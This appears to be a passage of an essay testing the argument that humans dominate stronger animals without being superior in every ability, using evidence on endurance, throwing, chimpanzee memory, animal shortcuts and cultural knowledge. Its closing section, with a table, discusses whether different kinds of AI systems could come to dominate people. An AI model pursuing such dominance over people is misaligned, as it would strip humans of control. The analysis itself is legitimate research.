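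Running far in hot places also depends on shedding heat, because muscles turn most of the energy they use into heat and a runner who overheats has to stop. People sweat over nearly all of their almost hairless bodies, and the evaporating sweat cools the skin. Most four-legged mammals rely much more on panting, which they cannot do well at a gallop. In 2004 Dennis Bramble and Daniel Lieberman argued that early members of the human genus evolved to run long distances, which helped them reach carcasses before other scavengers and chase prey until it overheated. Modern hunters who chase prey this way alternate walking with slow running over 15 to 30 kilometers.

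Critics replied that running uses a lot of energy and that anthropologists had rarely seen recent foragers hunt this way. Lieberman is also an author of the review by Marino and colleagues, so its support for the hypothesis is not independent. In 2024, Eugène Morin and Bruce Winterhalder reported nearly 400 historical and ethnographic accounts of endurance hunts from 272 places. They calculated that in some conditions such hunts could have brought in as much food for the effort as other traditional methods. The accounts suggest that the practice was not limited to a few desert peoples. However, travelers were probably more likely to write down a spectacular success than a failed chase, and the accounts cannot show what hominins did two million years ago. Hunters who lose sight of an antelope must also find it again from its tracks, so endurance alone doesn't explain their success.

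How human endurance ranks depends on which animals it is compared with. Humans have exceptional endurance for a primate, but sled dogs can pull loads for days in the cold at speeds no human runner could sustain. A horse usually wins the yearly race between runners and riders on horseback in the Welsh town of Llanwrtyd Wells. Humans do best over long distances on hot days, against animals that overheat.

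Throwing is probably the clearest physical advantage humans have. Other great apes throw things regularly, but according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* they usually throw underarm, over short distances and with poor aim. Humans throw overarm with force and accuracy. The movement starts in the legs and trunk and transfers energy to the shoulder, which stores some of it as elastic energy, as Neil Roach and colleagues described in 2013. The shoulder then releases this energy down the arm, so the object accelerates fastest just as it leaves the hand. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* states that no other primate can throw with as much control, speed, strength and accuracy.

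The anatomical features for this kind of throwing seem to have first occurred together in *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago. Its upper arm bone was less twisted than a modern human's, and nobody knows how that affected its aim. Chimpanzees throw badly even though their arms are stronger for their size. Throwing lets humans hurt a stronger animal while staying out of its reach.

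### How much inferiority the argument can claim

The fair comparison is between humans and one other species at a time, because dominance is a relation between two groups. No single animal has the cheetah's speed, the eagle's eyesight, the mouse's hearing and the gorilla's strength. Any species would look weak beside an animal that did, including the cheetah, which lacks the gorilla's strength and the eagle's eyesight.

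The second premise still holds after that comparison. Gorillas are stronger than humans, cheetahs are faster and eagles have sharper sight, yet people decide what happens to all three, which is more than the non-necessity conclusion requires. The premise doesn't depend on exaggerations such as the claim that a chimpanzee is five times as strong as a man, and a writer who makes that claim gives critics an easy error to attack.

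Humans have good eyes, great endurance in the heat and hands that can make tools, and they throw better than any other animal. The evidence therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that humans are physically poor and came to dominate by intellect alone. Anyone who argues that a few mental abilities are sufficient for dominance has to account for these physical advantages.

| Trait | Comparator | Size of gap | Quality of evidence |
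|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling strength, absolute | Chimpanzee | About equal | Weak: old tests on a few captive animals |
| Pulling and jumping, for body mass | Chimpanzee | Chimpanzee about 1.5 times better | Moderate: several studies with varied methods |
| Power of a muscle of similar size | Chimpanzee | Chimpanzee about 1.35 times better | Moderate: a model based on fibers from three animals |
| Top sprinting speed | Cheetah | Cheetah about twice as fast | Good: direct measurements |
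| Sharpness of sight in daylight | Wedge-tailed eagle | Eagle a little over twice as sharp | Moderate: tests on very few birds |
| Highest audible pitch | Dog; mouse | Dog about 2 times higher; mouse over 4 times | Good: hearing tests |
| Detecting odors | Mouse | Varies with the odor, in both directions | Weak: methods differ between laboratories |
| Distance walked in a day | Chimpanzee | Humans about 9–15 km, chimpanzees 2–4 km | Good for habits, weaker for limits |
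| Forceful, accurate throwing | Other great apes | Humans much better | Good on direction, little on size |

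## Comparing memory and other mental tasks

Human dominance despite physical weakness shows only that mental ability can outweigh strength. If people also do worse on some mental task than a species they dominate, then dominance doesn't require a lead in every kind of thinking either. Russell's example is chimpanzee memory, and the evidence for it comes mostly from one animal at Kyoto University.

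Tasks at which an animal outperforms people are easy to find if they can be very narrow, as in Kelly's example of the squirrel and its acorns. The argument is stronger if the task relies on an ability that people use all the time and the test is fair. A test can be unfair because the animal had more practice or wanted the reward more, or because the people misunderstood the task.

### How the masked-numeral task works

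In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) worked with three chimpanzee mothers and the child of each. One mother, Ai, already knew Arabic numerals, but the other five chimpanzees had never used them. Training began in 2004, when the children were four. The numerals 1 to 9 appeared at random places on a touch screen, and the chimpanzees had to touch them in ascending order. They could soon do this even when the sequence had gaps, such as 2, 3, 5, 8, 9.

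About a year later the researchers introduced the memory test. As soon as the chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the others, and it had to touch the squares in the right order. It could look for as long as it liked before the first touch. All six animals learned the task. The young generally did better than their mothers, and Ai's son Ayumu did best. Luck cannot explain these results, because the chance of guessing the order of *n* numerals is 1/*n*!, or 1 in 120 for five numerals and 1 in 362,880 for nine.

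Inoue and Matsuzawa fixed the viewing time to compare chimpanzees with people. After the subject touched a white circle, five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and then white squares covered them. The longest duration was about the average time before the first touch in the earlier version with five numerals. The shortest was too brief for the subject to move their eyes around the screen.

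Ai and Ayumu were the only chimpanzees that took this test. Nine university students also took it, according to the original paper, though some later accounts say three. Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student had one session of 50.

Science News' *Chimp Champ* reports that the chimpanzee Ayumu and the students both got the order right about 80% of the time when they had 650 milliseconds to look. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed at about 79%. His lead was statistically significant at the two shorter display times. The other chimpanzee, Ai, scored below the students' average, and her accuracy also fell with shorter displays. Because only one of the two chimpanzees beat the students, the results are weak support for a claim about chimpanzees in general.

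The gap in scores also looks larger than the gap in memory behind it. A subject who knows where *k* of the *n* numerals were, and guesses the rest, gets the whole sequence right with probability 1/(*n* − *k*)!. For five numerals this gives:

- two positions known: 1/3! = 17%
- three positions known: 1/2! = 50%
- four positions known: 1/1! = 100%

The students' score of 40% therefore fits remembering between two and three positions on average, and Ayumu's 79% fits remembering between three and four. This estimate is crude, because a subject can also touch the wrong square by accident, but it suggests that Ayumu remembered about one more numeral than the students.

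### What practice does to the result

The students were new to the task, whereas Ayumu had worked with numerals since he was four. Merlijn van Veen, a reader in the Netherlands, pointed to the effect of practice in a letter to Science News (2008). When he tried the test, he got about 70% right with five digits shown for 210 milliseconds. His score was self-reported, but controlled studies later supported his point about practice.

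*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practicing the task.

Cook and Wilson (2010) tried to copy the kind of training Ayumu had. When he could choose how long to look, he took very short looks. People with the same freedom look for longer because it makes them more accurate, so they would practice a different skill. Cook and Wilson therefore fixed the display at 650 milliseconds and trained two students on five digits, with 200 trials a day, five days a week, for 15,000 trials in all. By the end, the students scored 100% and 98%.

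*Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh, 2013) reports that the same two students scored 93% and 97% at 210 milliseconds. A later review gives 90%, but all of these scores are well above Ayumu's. The students' scores also fell only slightly from 650 to 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa had likened Ayumu's steady scores to eidetic imagery, the ability to keep a detailed picture of a scene in mind after it disappears. If ordinary students' scores also stay steady after training, steady scores are not a sign of a special kind of memory.

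Another doubt is that the white squares may not erase the visual trace of an image as well as a busy pattern would. The visual system keeps this trace for a fraction of a second after the image disappears. With patterned squares, Cook and Wilson's students scored 77% and 81.5%, so the original task probably measures this trace in part. The students still scored about as well as Ayumu did with the easier white squares.

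These two studies trained only four people. One person who can do what Ayumu does is enough to refute the claim that humans cannot, but four people are too few to show how well people in general would do after training, or whether they learn the task faster than chimpanzees do.

The correction spread more slowly than the claim. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins corrects his own earlier post about Ayumu and quotes a letter to *Science* in which Cook and Wilson call the human participants' lack of practice a "basic methodological error". In 2012, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that Ayumu might have synaesthesia and automatically see a color with each numeral. Terhune and colleagues answered that Ayumu's training involved no colors and that people with synaesthesia have only a modest advantage in memory. They also saw no need for an extraordinary explanation, since trained students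 had outscored Ayumu.

### Matsuzawa's reply and longer sequences

Tetsuro Matsuzawa, who led the research, did not accept the practice objection. In NHPR's *The Ultimate Animal Experience?* (2014) he calls the skill "something a chimpanzee can do immediately" and says he does not understand why people need to be superior in everything. He may be right about people's motives, but they don't affect whether the comparison was fair. "Immediately" is true in the sense that Ayumu reached his usual level in his first session with fixed viewing times, but by then he had long practiced a version that differed mainly in letting him control the viewing time.

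According to Main's *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans*, Matsuzawa said at a scientific meeting in 2013 that all six chimpanzees tested could quickly remember the location and order of nine digits, and that ordinary people could not. If he meant the version in which the animal decides how long to look, the result is little use for comparing chimpanzees with people unless the people look for equally short times. In the published comparison with fixed viewing times, Ai did worse than the students.

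His better evidence comes from longer sequences. In 2009 he reported that Ayumu could order eight numerals correctly about 80% of the time after seeing them for 210 milliseconds. By the guessing formula above, Ayumu would need to remember between six and seven positions to score that well. People in the studies by Silberberg and Kearns and by Cook and Wilson matched or beat Ayumu only on five numerals.

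In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game to see whether testing more people would find some as good as Ayumu. About 170 volunteers played some 16,500 trials in a month. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players had averages within 5% of Ayumu's. With nine numerals, players succeeded in 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player got 18% right over 174 trials. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that people can do better than the 2007 study suggested, but that chimpanzees are still better.

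Their game doesn't settle the matter. It was easier than the Kyoto test in one respect, because the numerals always ran upward from 1 without gaps, so players could work out some they had missed. Some of the 66 may also have been lucky over a handful of trials. But the median player completed only 24 trials, compared with 15,000 for each of Cook and Wilson's students, and practice strongly predicted success in the game. Ayumu has a real lead on eight numerals, but no one has yet trained people on that many for months, so the lead remains unexplained and may be peculiar to him.

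Matsuzawa thinks humans gave up this kind of memory for language. VOA reports his view that people don't need it because they can talk. He has also suggested that the meanings people attach to numerals make it harder to remember where the numerals were. Roberts and Quillinan tested the second idea by replacing the numerals with colors, arrows, letters and arbitrary signs. If meaning were the obstacle, players should have improved, but they got about 10% fewer symbols right. The signs were less familiar than numerals, which may have hidden a benefit from removing the meanings, but there is no evidence of one.

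### Other tests of ape memory

If chimpanzees had better working memory than humans, they should also do well on other tests of it. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Psychologists consider it central to human thinking, partly because children's scores at age five predict their later school results better than IQ does.

*On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews the evidence and puts chimpanzees' working memory capacity at about two items, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for human adults. It places chimpanzees at the level of a child of four or five. One study it cites used an on-screen, joystick-controlled version of the game in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. Chimpanzees did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs of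 abstract dot pictures and no better than chance with four. People beat chance by a wider margin as the researchers added pairs.

Chimpanzees did better at a search for hidden food. In *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction*, Völter and colleagues (2019) had zoo chimpanzees collect food by opening boxes one at a time, without returning to any they had emptied. In one version, the boxes looked different from one another and the researchers shuffled them after every choice, so the chimpanzees had to remember the opened boxes by appearance rather than location. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that the best chimpanzees remembered at least four items, and that one remembered more than seven.

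Read and colleagues object that Völter's team compared the best chimpanzees with average children. In the shuffled version, only one chimpanzee, Kofi, got as far as six boxes. He opened an average of 5.67 before making a mistake, compared with 4.0 for seven-year-old children. Read and colleagues excluded Kofi as an outlier, estimated how the others would have done with six boxes, and got an average of 3.36, about the level of a child just under four. Excluding the best performer lowers the average, so this estimate may be too low. But they are right that a comparison between species should not match the best of one against average members of the other, and this also applies to Ayumu.

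Read and colleagues' figure of two items is less well supported than their criticism. For Ai, it rests on a test in which she ordered five numerals correctly in 13 of 20 trials. She touched the first numeral while it was still visible, and the last was the only square left, so she needed to remember only three. If she remembered two of those and guessed between the remaining two squares, she would succeed half the time. They calculate that 13 successes in 20 is not significantly better than half, but a test with so few trials could easily fail to detect a better memory.

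They also argue that Ayumu's feat isn't working memory, because he loses the ability when eight numerals stay on the screen for 650 milliseconds. In the 2007 test with five numerals, he did about equally well at all three display times. Even so, chimpanzees as a group did not outperform human adults on any broad test described here, and they did far worse in the card game.

### Games, shortcuts and hidden prizes

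Researchers have also reported that animals beat people at mental tasks other than memory. Christopher Martin and colleagues, including Matsuzawa, published a study of competitive games in 2014. Two chimpanzees sat at separate screens, and each chose left or right without seeing the other's choice. One earned food if the choices matched and the other if they differed. An opponent who notices a predictable habit can exploit it, so each player should mix the two choices at random in the right proportions.

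Game theory gives those proportions. Suppose the matcher earns three pieces of apple for a match on the left and one for a match on the right, while the opponent earns the same for either mismatch. If the opponent chooses left with probability *q*, the matcher expects 3*q* from choosing left and 1 − *q* from choosing right. The opponent avoids being exploited only when these are equal, so *q* = 1/4. The matcher should choose left half the time, even though a match there earns three times as much. People in such games tend to favor the side with the larger reward.

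The chimpanzees' choices shifted as the rewards changed and came very close to the predicted proportions, closer than the choices of two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Guinea. Misleading instructions probably do not explain the difference, because the people also started without knowing their opponents' rewards and could not talk to each other. Practice and motivation are harder to rule out, since the chimpanzees had long experience with touch-screen tasks and played for food.

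The chimpanzees and people in Martin's study never played each other. Against an opponent who mixes choices in exactly the predicted proportions, every choice earns the same on average, so a person who favored the wrong choice would lose nothing. The study is good evidence that chimpanzees adjust well to a rival's behavior, but weaker evidence that people are worse at competing.

Other experiments test whether subjects will abandon a learned habit for a shortcut. In 2019 Julia Watzek, Sarah Pope and Sarah Brosnan taught 60 people, 22 capuchin monkeys and 7 rhesus macaques to select three icons in a fixed order for a reward. For 96 trials only the full sequence worked, but in the next 96 subjects could skip straight to the last icon. Both kinds of monkey took the shortcut significantly more often than people did, and the people who took it started later. In an earlier version with 15 baboons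 and 104 people, the learned rule kept most of the people but almost none of the baboons from using the shortcut.

Practice doesn't explain this result as it does Ayumu's, because more practice might have made the people cling to the rule even harder. Motivation may explain some of it, since a hungry monkey that skips two steps gets its food sooner, while a volunteer saves only a second or two. People may also have taken the rule as an instruction from the experimenter. In the baboon study, children aged seven to ten abandoned the rule more readily than teenagers and adults, which fits the idea that people learn to stick to procedures as they grow up. Sticking to a procedure is often sensible when the teacher knows more than the learner. So people are probably slower than these monkeys to look for a shortcut on their own, but there is no reason to think they couldn't use one if someone explained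 it.

Pigeons have outdone people on the Monty Hall problem. A player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the player switch to the remaining one. The first pick wins one time in three, so switching wins two times in three, but most people stay. In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder gave pigeons a version with three lighted keys and grain as the prize. The birds switched on about a third of trials on the first day and on about 96% after a month. Students who played 200 rounds ended up switching only about two-thirds of the time.

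Someone who switches two-thirds of the time wins (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 of rounds, or 56%, compared with 67% for someone who always switches. The pigeons had many more days to learn, so practice may again be a cause. But 200 rounds is a fairly long trial for a species that supposedly learns faster, and the students' theories about chance may have got in their way. The test did not include an explanation of the problem, though one can help people, unlike pigeons. The result therefore shows a weakness in how people learn odds from experience, but it does not show that they are unable to work the odds out.

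### The argument without Ayumu

Russell's claim about chimpanzee memory is not well supported. One young chimpanzee outscored untrained students on five numerals, but trained students have since outscored him. His result with eight numerals may be an exception, but it comes from one animal, and people have not had comparable training. Food-caching birds would be a better example of animal memory, since they find thousands of seeds months after hiding them.

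The evidence on shortcuts is stronger than the evidence on numerals, because two experiments with different monkeys had similar results and extra practice is not an obvious explanation. The shortcut evidence concerns what people tend to do rather than what they can do. That may still count as an inferiority, since people often have to notice opportunities without being told about them.

Even without Ayumu, the argument shows that a group can dominate without being superior in every ability, and one sound example of a mental weakness is enough to show the same for every *mental* ability. But it loses its most impressive example, a human weakness in something central to intelligence. The remaining weaknesses are narrow, and people can overcome several of them through training or explanation. None shows that a group can control another while being worse at working memory, planning or learning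 in general.

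## Finding which human advantages mattered

This evidence does not refute the reply that humans dominate because they are ahead in the abilities that matter. Whether that reply explains anything depends on how one identifies those abilities.

An argument that an ability mattered is circular if its only evidence is that the winners had more of it. If gorillas dominated humans, the same reasoning would show that grip strength and long canine teeth mattered. By that standard, far too many abilities would also matter. Humans are better than gorillas at whistling, juggling and long division, but it is implausible that all of these helped humans take over gorilla habitat.

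To call an ability decisive is to make a claim about causes, and several kinds of evidence bear on it without assuming the answer:

- Is there a mechanism by which the ability gives control, and does it predict anything besides the outcome it was meant to explain?
- What happened to other species that had the ability but lacked something else?
- How do people manage when they lose the advantage and keep the rest?
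- Did dominance follow soon after the advantage appeared?

None of these tests is conclusive, because only one species has done what humans have done. Pinker (2010) points out in *The Cognitive Niche* that this rules out the usual statistical check of whether a trait and an outcome go together across many species.

### Darwin's answer to the Duke of Argyll

Charles Darwin's reply to a critic, the Duke of Argyll, already contains the two main candidates, intellect and cooperation. Argyll argued in 1869 that natural selection could not have produced humans, because the human body had changed "in the direction of greater physical helplessness and weakness". He listed bare skin, the lack of large teeth or claws, low strength and speed, and a poor sense of smell. Darwin added in *The Descent of Man* that humans also cannot climb quickly to escape their enemies, which he considered a more serious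 weakness.

Darwin disputed some of the list. Only male apes have full-sized canine teeth, which they use mainly to fight rivals, and the females survive without them. Losing hair does little harm in a warm climate. He thought the rest was more than made up for by intellect, which let people make weapons and tools, and by social qualities, which led them to help one another. He pointed out that peoples of small build lived in the Arctic and among the dangerous animals of southern Africa. Those peoples had both tools and companions, so we cannot tell from this example which mattered more.

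Darwin also suggested that descending from a weak animal could have been a great advantage to humans, because an animal that could defend itself against any enemy, like the gorilla, might never have become social. This suggestion has not held up well. Gorillas, lions, elephants and killer whales all live in groups, and plenty of weak animals live alone.

Darwin thought that the early male ancestors of humans had large canines, which shrank as the males took to fighting with stones and clubs. If he was right, some human weaknesses are results of the advantages that made up for them, and humans did not have their present mix of strengths and weaknesses before they began to rise to dominance. They could survive losing their natural weapons because they already had stones and clubs. A species that lost its natural weapons before it had replacements might have died out.

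### The cognitive niche

The best-known explanation of how intellect turns into control is the *cognitive niche*, a term that John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced in 1987 and the psychologist Steven Pinker later developed. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which is harmed by losing it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armor or stealth, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve ways around these defenses, and both sides keep adapting over many generations.

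Humans can get around a defense by figuring out how it works. They can invent a trap, test it and improve it within a lifetime. Prey can evolve a defense against the trap only over generations, as the more easily caught animals leave fewer offspring.

Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognized an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance. They lit a slow-burning piece of termite nest there and watched where the smoke came out so they could seal the other exits. After they dug several holes and found nothing, one man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. A burrow protects armadillos well against most predators, but they could not evolve a defense against the vine before the next hunt.

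This mechanism also predicts that humans should have the most trouble with species that breed fast, because those species can evolve defenses soonest. An elephant generation lasts about 25 years. In that time, mosquitoes in a warm climate, which produce a new generation about every two weeks, have about 650 generations in which to adapt to a new weapon. Mosquitoes have in fact evolved resistance to one insecticide after another, and humans do not dominate them.

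Prehistoric extinctions are also consistent with this. Pinker notes that people are thought to have caused many extinctions of large animals wherever they first arrived. Africa lost a smaller share of its large animals than Australia or the Americas did. African animals had lived alongside tool-using hominins for more than two million years, so they may have had time to evolve a wariness that animals elsewhere lacked, although the continents' climates also changed differently.

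The mechanism depends on the speed of invention, but it leaves open who does the inventing. The vine trick works on an armadillo whether one clever hunter thought of it or it developed over centuries. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich also hold that humans produce useful tools much faster than genes change bodies, but they credit cultural evolution, in which people copy what others do, alter it slightly and pass it on.

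### Clever animals, hands and Neanderthals

Considerable intelligence has evolved several times. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI and human culture, lists crows and their relatives, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and other cephalopods, and nonhuman primates, and claims that they all reached similar limits. It proposes that humans were simply the first to get past those limits, as some species had to be, and that human culture then grew too quickly for another species to catch up. This may be part of the answer, but dolphins had large brains millions of years before humans did, so we still need to explain why they weren't first.

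Ancient Greek philosophers disagreed about the importance of hands. Aristotle reports in *Parts of Animals* that Anaxagoras considered humans the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle thought it more reasonable that humans have hands because they are the most intelligent. He argued that nature gives a tool to whoever can use it, as a sensible person would give a flute to someone who already plays. He also rejected the complaint, found in Plato's *Protagoras*, that humans came into the world unarmed. Other animals, he replied, have one means of defense and cannot change it, but a hand can hold a spear, a sword or anything else.

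The fossil record supports Anaxagoras on the order of events. According to Pinker, grasping hands and upright walking both came before the brain expanded and tools developed. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous, but in an animal with hands, any improvement in imagining how to alter the world could lead to tools useful enough to outweigh those drawbacks. Aristotle was still right that hands achieve little without the ability to direct them. Monkeys and apes also have grasping hands, but none dominates other species to nearly the extent that humans do.

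Pinker finds it tantalizing that octopuses have eight grasping arms and are highly intelligent, though he knows of no review that has checked whether the two traits go together across species. But most octopuses live only a year or two, largely alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she can't pass on what she learned. Elephants live long lives in close social groups and have a trunk that can grasp, but they have no grammatical language. These comparisons suggest that humans benefited from a combination of traits. There are too few such species, and they differ in too many other ways, to show which of those traits were essential.

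Neanderthals provide the closest comparison. They had hands, fire and stone tools, hunted large animals and were more heavily built than modern humans. Their brains were about as large, and Darwin conceded that the famous Neanderthal skull was "well developed and capacious". Yet *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) places them among the earlier hominins that never spread beyond Africa and temperate southern Eurasia. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe.

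A large brain, a strong body and tools were therefore not enough, but it is less clear what Neanderthals lacked. Their DNA indicates small, scattered populations, which would have had fewer inventors and fewer people to learn from. Their brains may also have worked differently in ways that skulls do not reveal. Neanderthals and modern humans also interbred, so one species did not simply defeat the other.

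### People without local knowledge

Intelligent explorers have repeatedly struggled to survive where they lacked the knowledge that local people inherit. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two ships and food for three years to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now Arctic Canada, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years.

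Living there required many difficult skills, which Boyd and colleagues describe. Inuit women sewed waterproof boots with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. Families heated snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat, and kept the warmth in with long, low entrance tunnels. A hunter opened a seal's breathing hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and probed its shape with a piece of antler. The hunter then stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until a tuft of down over the hole moved. Franklin's men had two years to work out such methods and did not. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, asked the Netsilik Inuit to teach him, and survived.

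Henrich and McElreath tell a similar story in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* about Robert Burke, who set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. He left his base camp at Cooper's Creek with three men, five loaded camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food. They took eight weeks to reach the northern coast and ate their pack animals on the way back. One man died on the journey, and Burke and William Wills later starved near the creek, where Aboriginal people caught fish and knew how to make a local fern safe to eat. The last man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in. *Cultural evolution* (2015) treats such expeditions as a recurring pattern.

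Differences in group size and health complicate the comparison between Franklin and Amundsen. Netsilik groups were small, and Amundsen had a crew of six. Franklin had more than a hundred men, and even expert hunters might have struggled to feed that many in one place. His men were also sick, possibly with lead poisoning from their tinned food. Failing to find enough food is also different from being dominated by another species, but people who cannot live in a region have little control over the animals there.

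The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence, because they lost knowledge in a place they already knew. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). The Polar Inuit remembered these tools but couldn't make them. They couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful char in their streams, and their numbers fell. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and the population grew.

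Nothing suggests that their intelligence changed in those forty years. They survived, though, so losing part of a culture is different from losing all of it. Boyd and colleagues also cite Tasmania, where the range of tools shrank after the island was cut off from the mainland, but archaeologists dispute why.

People have also tried the opposite experiment, giving human culture to an animal without a human brain. Chimpanzees raised in human homes learn some human habits but, as Boyd and colleagues acknowledge, do not become human. Shared knowledge is useful only to an animal whose brain can absorb it, so *Limits to Learning* is wrong to claim that chimpanzees and humans differ little or not at all in individual intelligence.

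### The delay before dominance

People with brains as large as today's lived in Africa about 300,000 years ago, but Boyd and colleagues date behaviorally modern people there to about 70,000 years ago. For most of the time that humans have had large brains, they were one African mammal among many. Behaviorally modern people left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and had occupied almost every habitat on land by 5,000. The great whales had little to fear from people until the last few centuries. *From hominins to humans* (Sterelny, 2011) addresses the long-running debate about the gap between modern anatomy and modern behavior.

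The gap counts against any account in which a large brain is enough for dominance. Individual intelligence could still explain dominance if brains kept changing in ways other than size. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the human braincase reached its present shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But some human populations had largely separated well before then, and their descendants have the same mental abilities, so the essential capacities are probably older than the spread out of Africa.

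In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) suggest that the size and connectedness of populations also mattered. They had people and simple learning programs produce virtual artifacts in an experiment. Human reasoning played an important part in the innovations, but groups made more complex artifacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. Groups did best when it was easy to learn from others and when the population was large but only partly connected. Groups with limited contact can try different things and then have more to combine when they meet. Derex and Boyd propose that a change in contact between ancient groups could have set off modern behavior without any change in the brain. A computer experiment can show that this is possible, but not that it happened.

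### Individual intelligence and collective knowledge

Boyd and colleagues argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone what even the simplest foraging society knows, so humans occupy a *cultural niche* rather than a cognitive one. People often follow good practices without knowing why they work. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* uses the preparation of bitter manioc, which contains cyanide, as an example of a practice that individual intelligence could ruin. Long soaking and toasting remove the poison. A cook who reasoned that she could stop once the bitterness was gone would slowly poison her family, because amounts too small to taste still do serious harm over the years.

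Children seem suited to learning practices like this. When an adult includes unnecessary steps in opening a puzzle box, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones. The same tendency may explain people's reluctance to take a shortcut in the monkey experiments.

A simple model shows why passing knowledge on could matter so much. Suppose each of *N* people adds *v* useful ideas in a generation, and a share *r* of the existing stock *S* survives into the next. The stock stops growing when the new ideas just replace the lost ones:

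*S* = *rS* + *Nv*, so *S* = *Nv* / (1 − *r*)

*S* is 2*Nv* if half the stock survives each generation and 100*Nv* if 99% survives. Improving retention from 50% to 99% multiplies the stock by 50, whereas doubling everyone's inventiveness only doubles it. The model leaves out almost everything about real societies, but it shows how species with only moderately different brains could end up with very different amounts of knowledge.

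One answer is that intelligence made all this possible. In the model, there is nothing to pass on if *v* is zero. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that social learning takes hold reliably only among agents of intermediate capacity. Less capable agents give cues too unreliable to be worth copying, and more capable agents have little need to copy. Whether this holds across real species still needs testing.

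Copying on its own may not help a population, according to evolutionary models that Boyd and colleagues describe. Suppose a skill is worth 10 units but working it out alone uses up 3, for a net gain of 7. The first imitators gain nearly 10 because they copy people who learned from current conditions. As imitation spreads, imitators increasingly copy other imitators, and more of what they learn is out of date or suited to another place. Imitation stops spreading when its average gain falls to 7, which leaves everyone as well off as if nobody had copied.

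Copying benefits a population only if it increases the supply of good ideas as well as saving effort. It can do this if people work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, make small improvements to what they copy, or copy whoever is most successful. Copying the most successful person requires little more than being able to identify them.

Boyd and colleagues describe an invention that involved reasoning, copying and luck. In the 1820s, hunters in West Greenland could not shoot from their kayaks because the boats veered off course while they aimed. A respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they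 turned out to work. Over the next fifty years, small improvements turned the plate into a proper keel.

Pinker includes cooperation and language in the cognitive niche alongside causal reasoning, and expects that each made the others more valuable. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reverses the usual order, treating advanced human thinking as a result of selection for passing on culture. In *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) describe cognition and sociality as influencing each other, and add that living in groups can reduce the need for cognition as well as increase it.

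Which human advantages mattered depends on which difference one wants to explain. Humans and chimpanzees differ in both individual intelligence and shared knowledge, and the human lead probably needed both. Over the past 50,000 years, human brains have changed little, while knowledge, population and organization have changed enormously, so those three must account for most of the increase in human power over that period.

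### What the accounts predict for uneven AI systems

An AI system need not combine these advantages the way humans do. Two imaginary systems show where the accounts disagree. One is a single program that reasons much better than any person but keeps nothing it learns from one task to the next. The other is many copies of a program that reasons about as well as an ordinary person, and the copies share everything they learn.

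| What made humans dominant | The brilliant program working alone | The ordinary program with many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | Could dominate people | No special threat |
| The cognitive niche: reasoning, cooperation and language | Lacks part of the combination | Could dominate if it invents faster than people respond |
| The cultural niche: accumulated knowledge | Limited to what it knew at the start | Could dominate, given time and chances to experiment |
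| Hands, as a necessary condition | Needs machines or people to act for it | Needs machines or people to act for it |

The cognitive niche supports predictions about AI less than it first seems to. Humans had a huge advantage over prey because they could change their methods in days or years, while prey needed generations to adapt. People facing an AI system, unlike prey, can invent, talk to one another and change their plans within hours. The system would have a similar advantage over people only if it could devise new methods much faster than they could understand and counter them, and the animal case provides no evidence either way.

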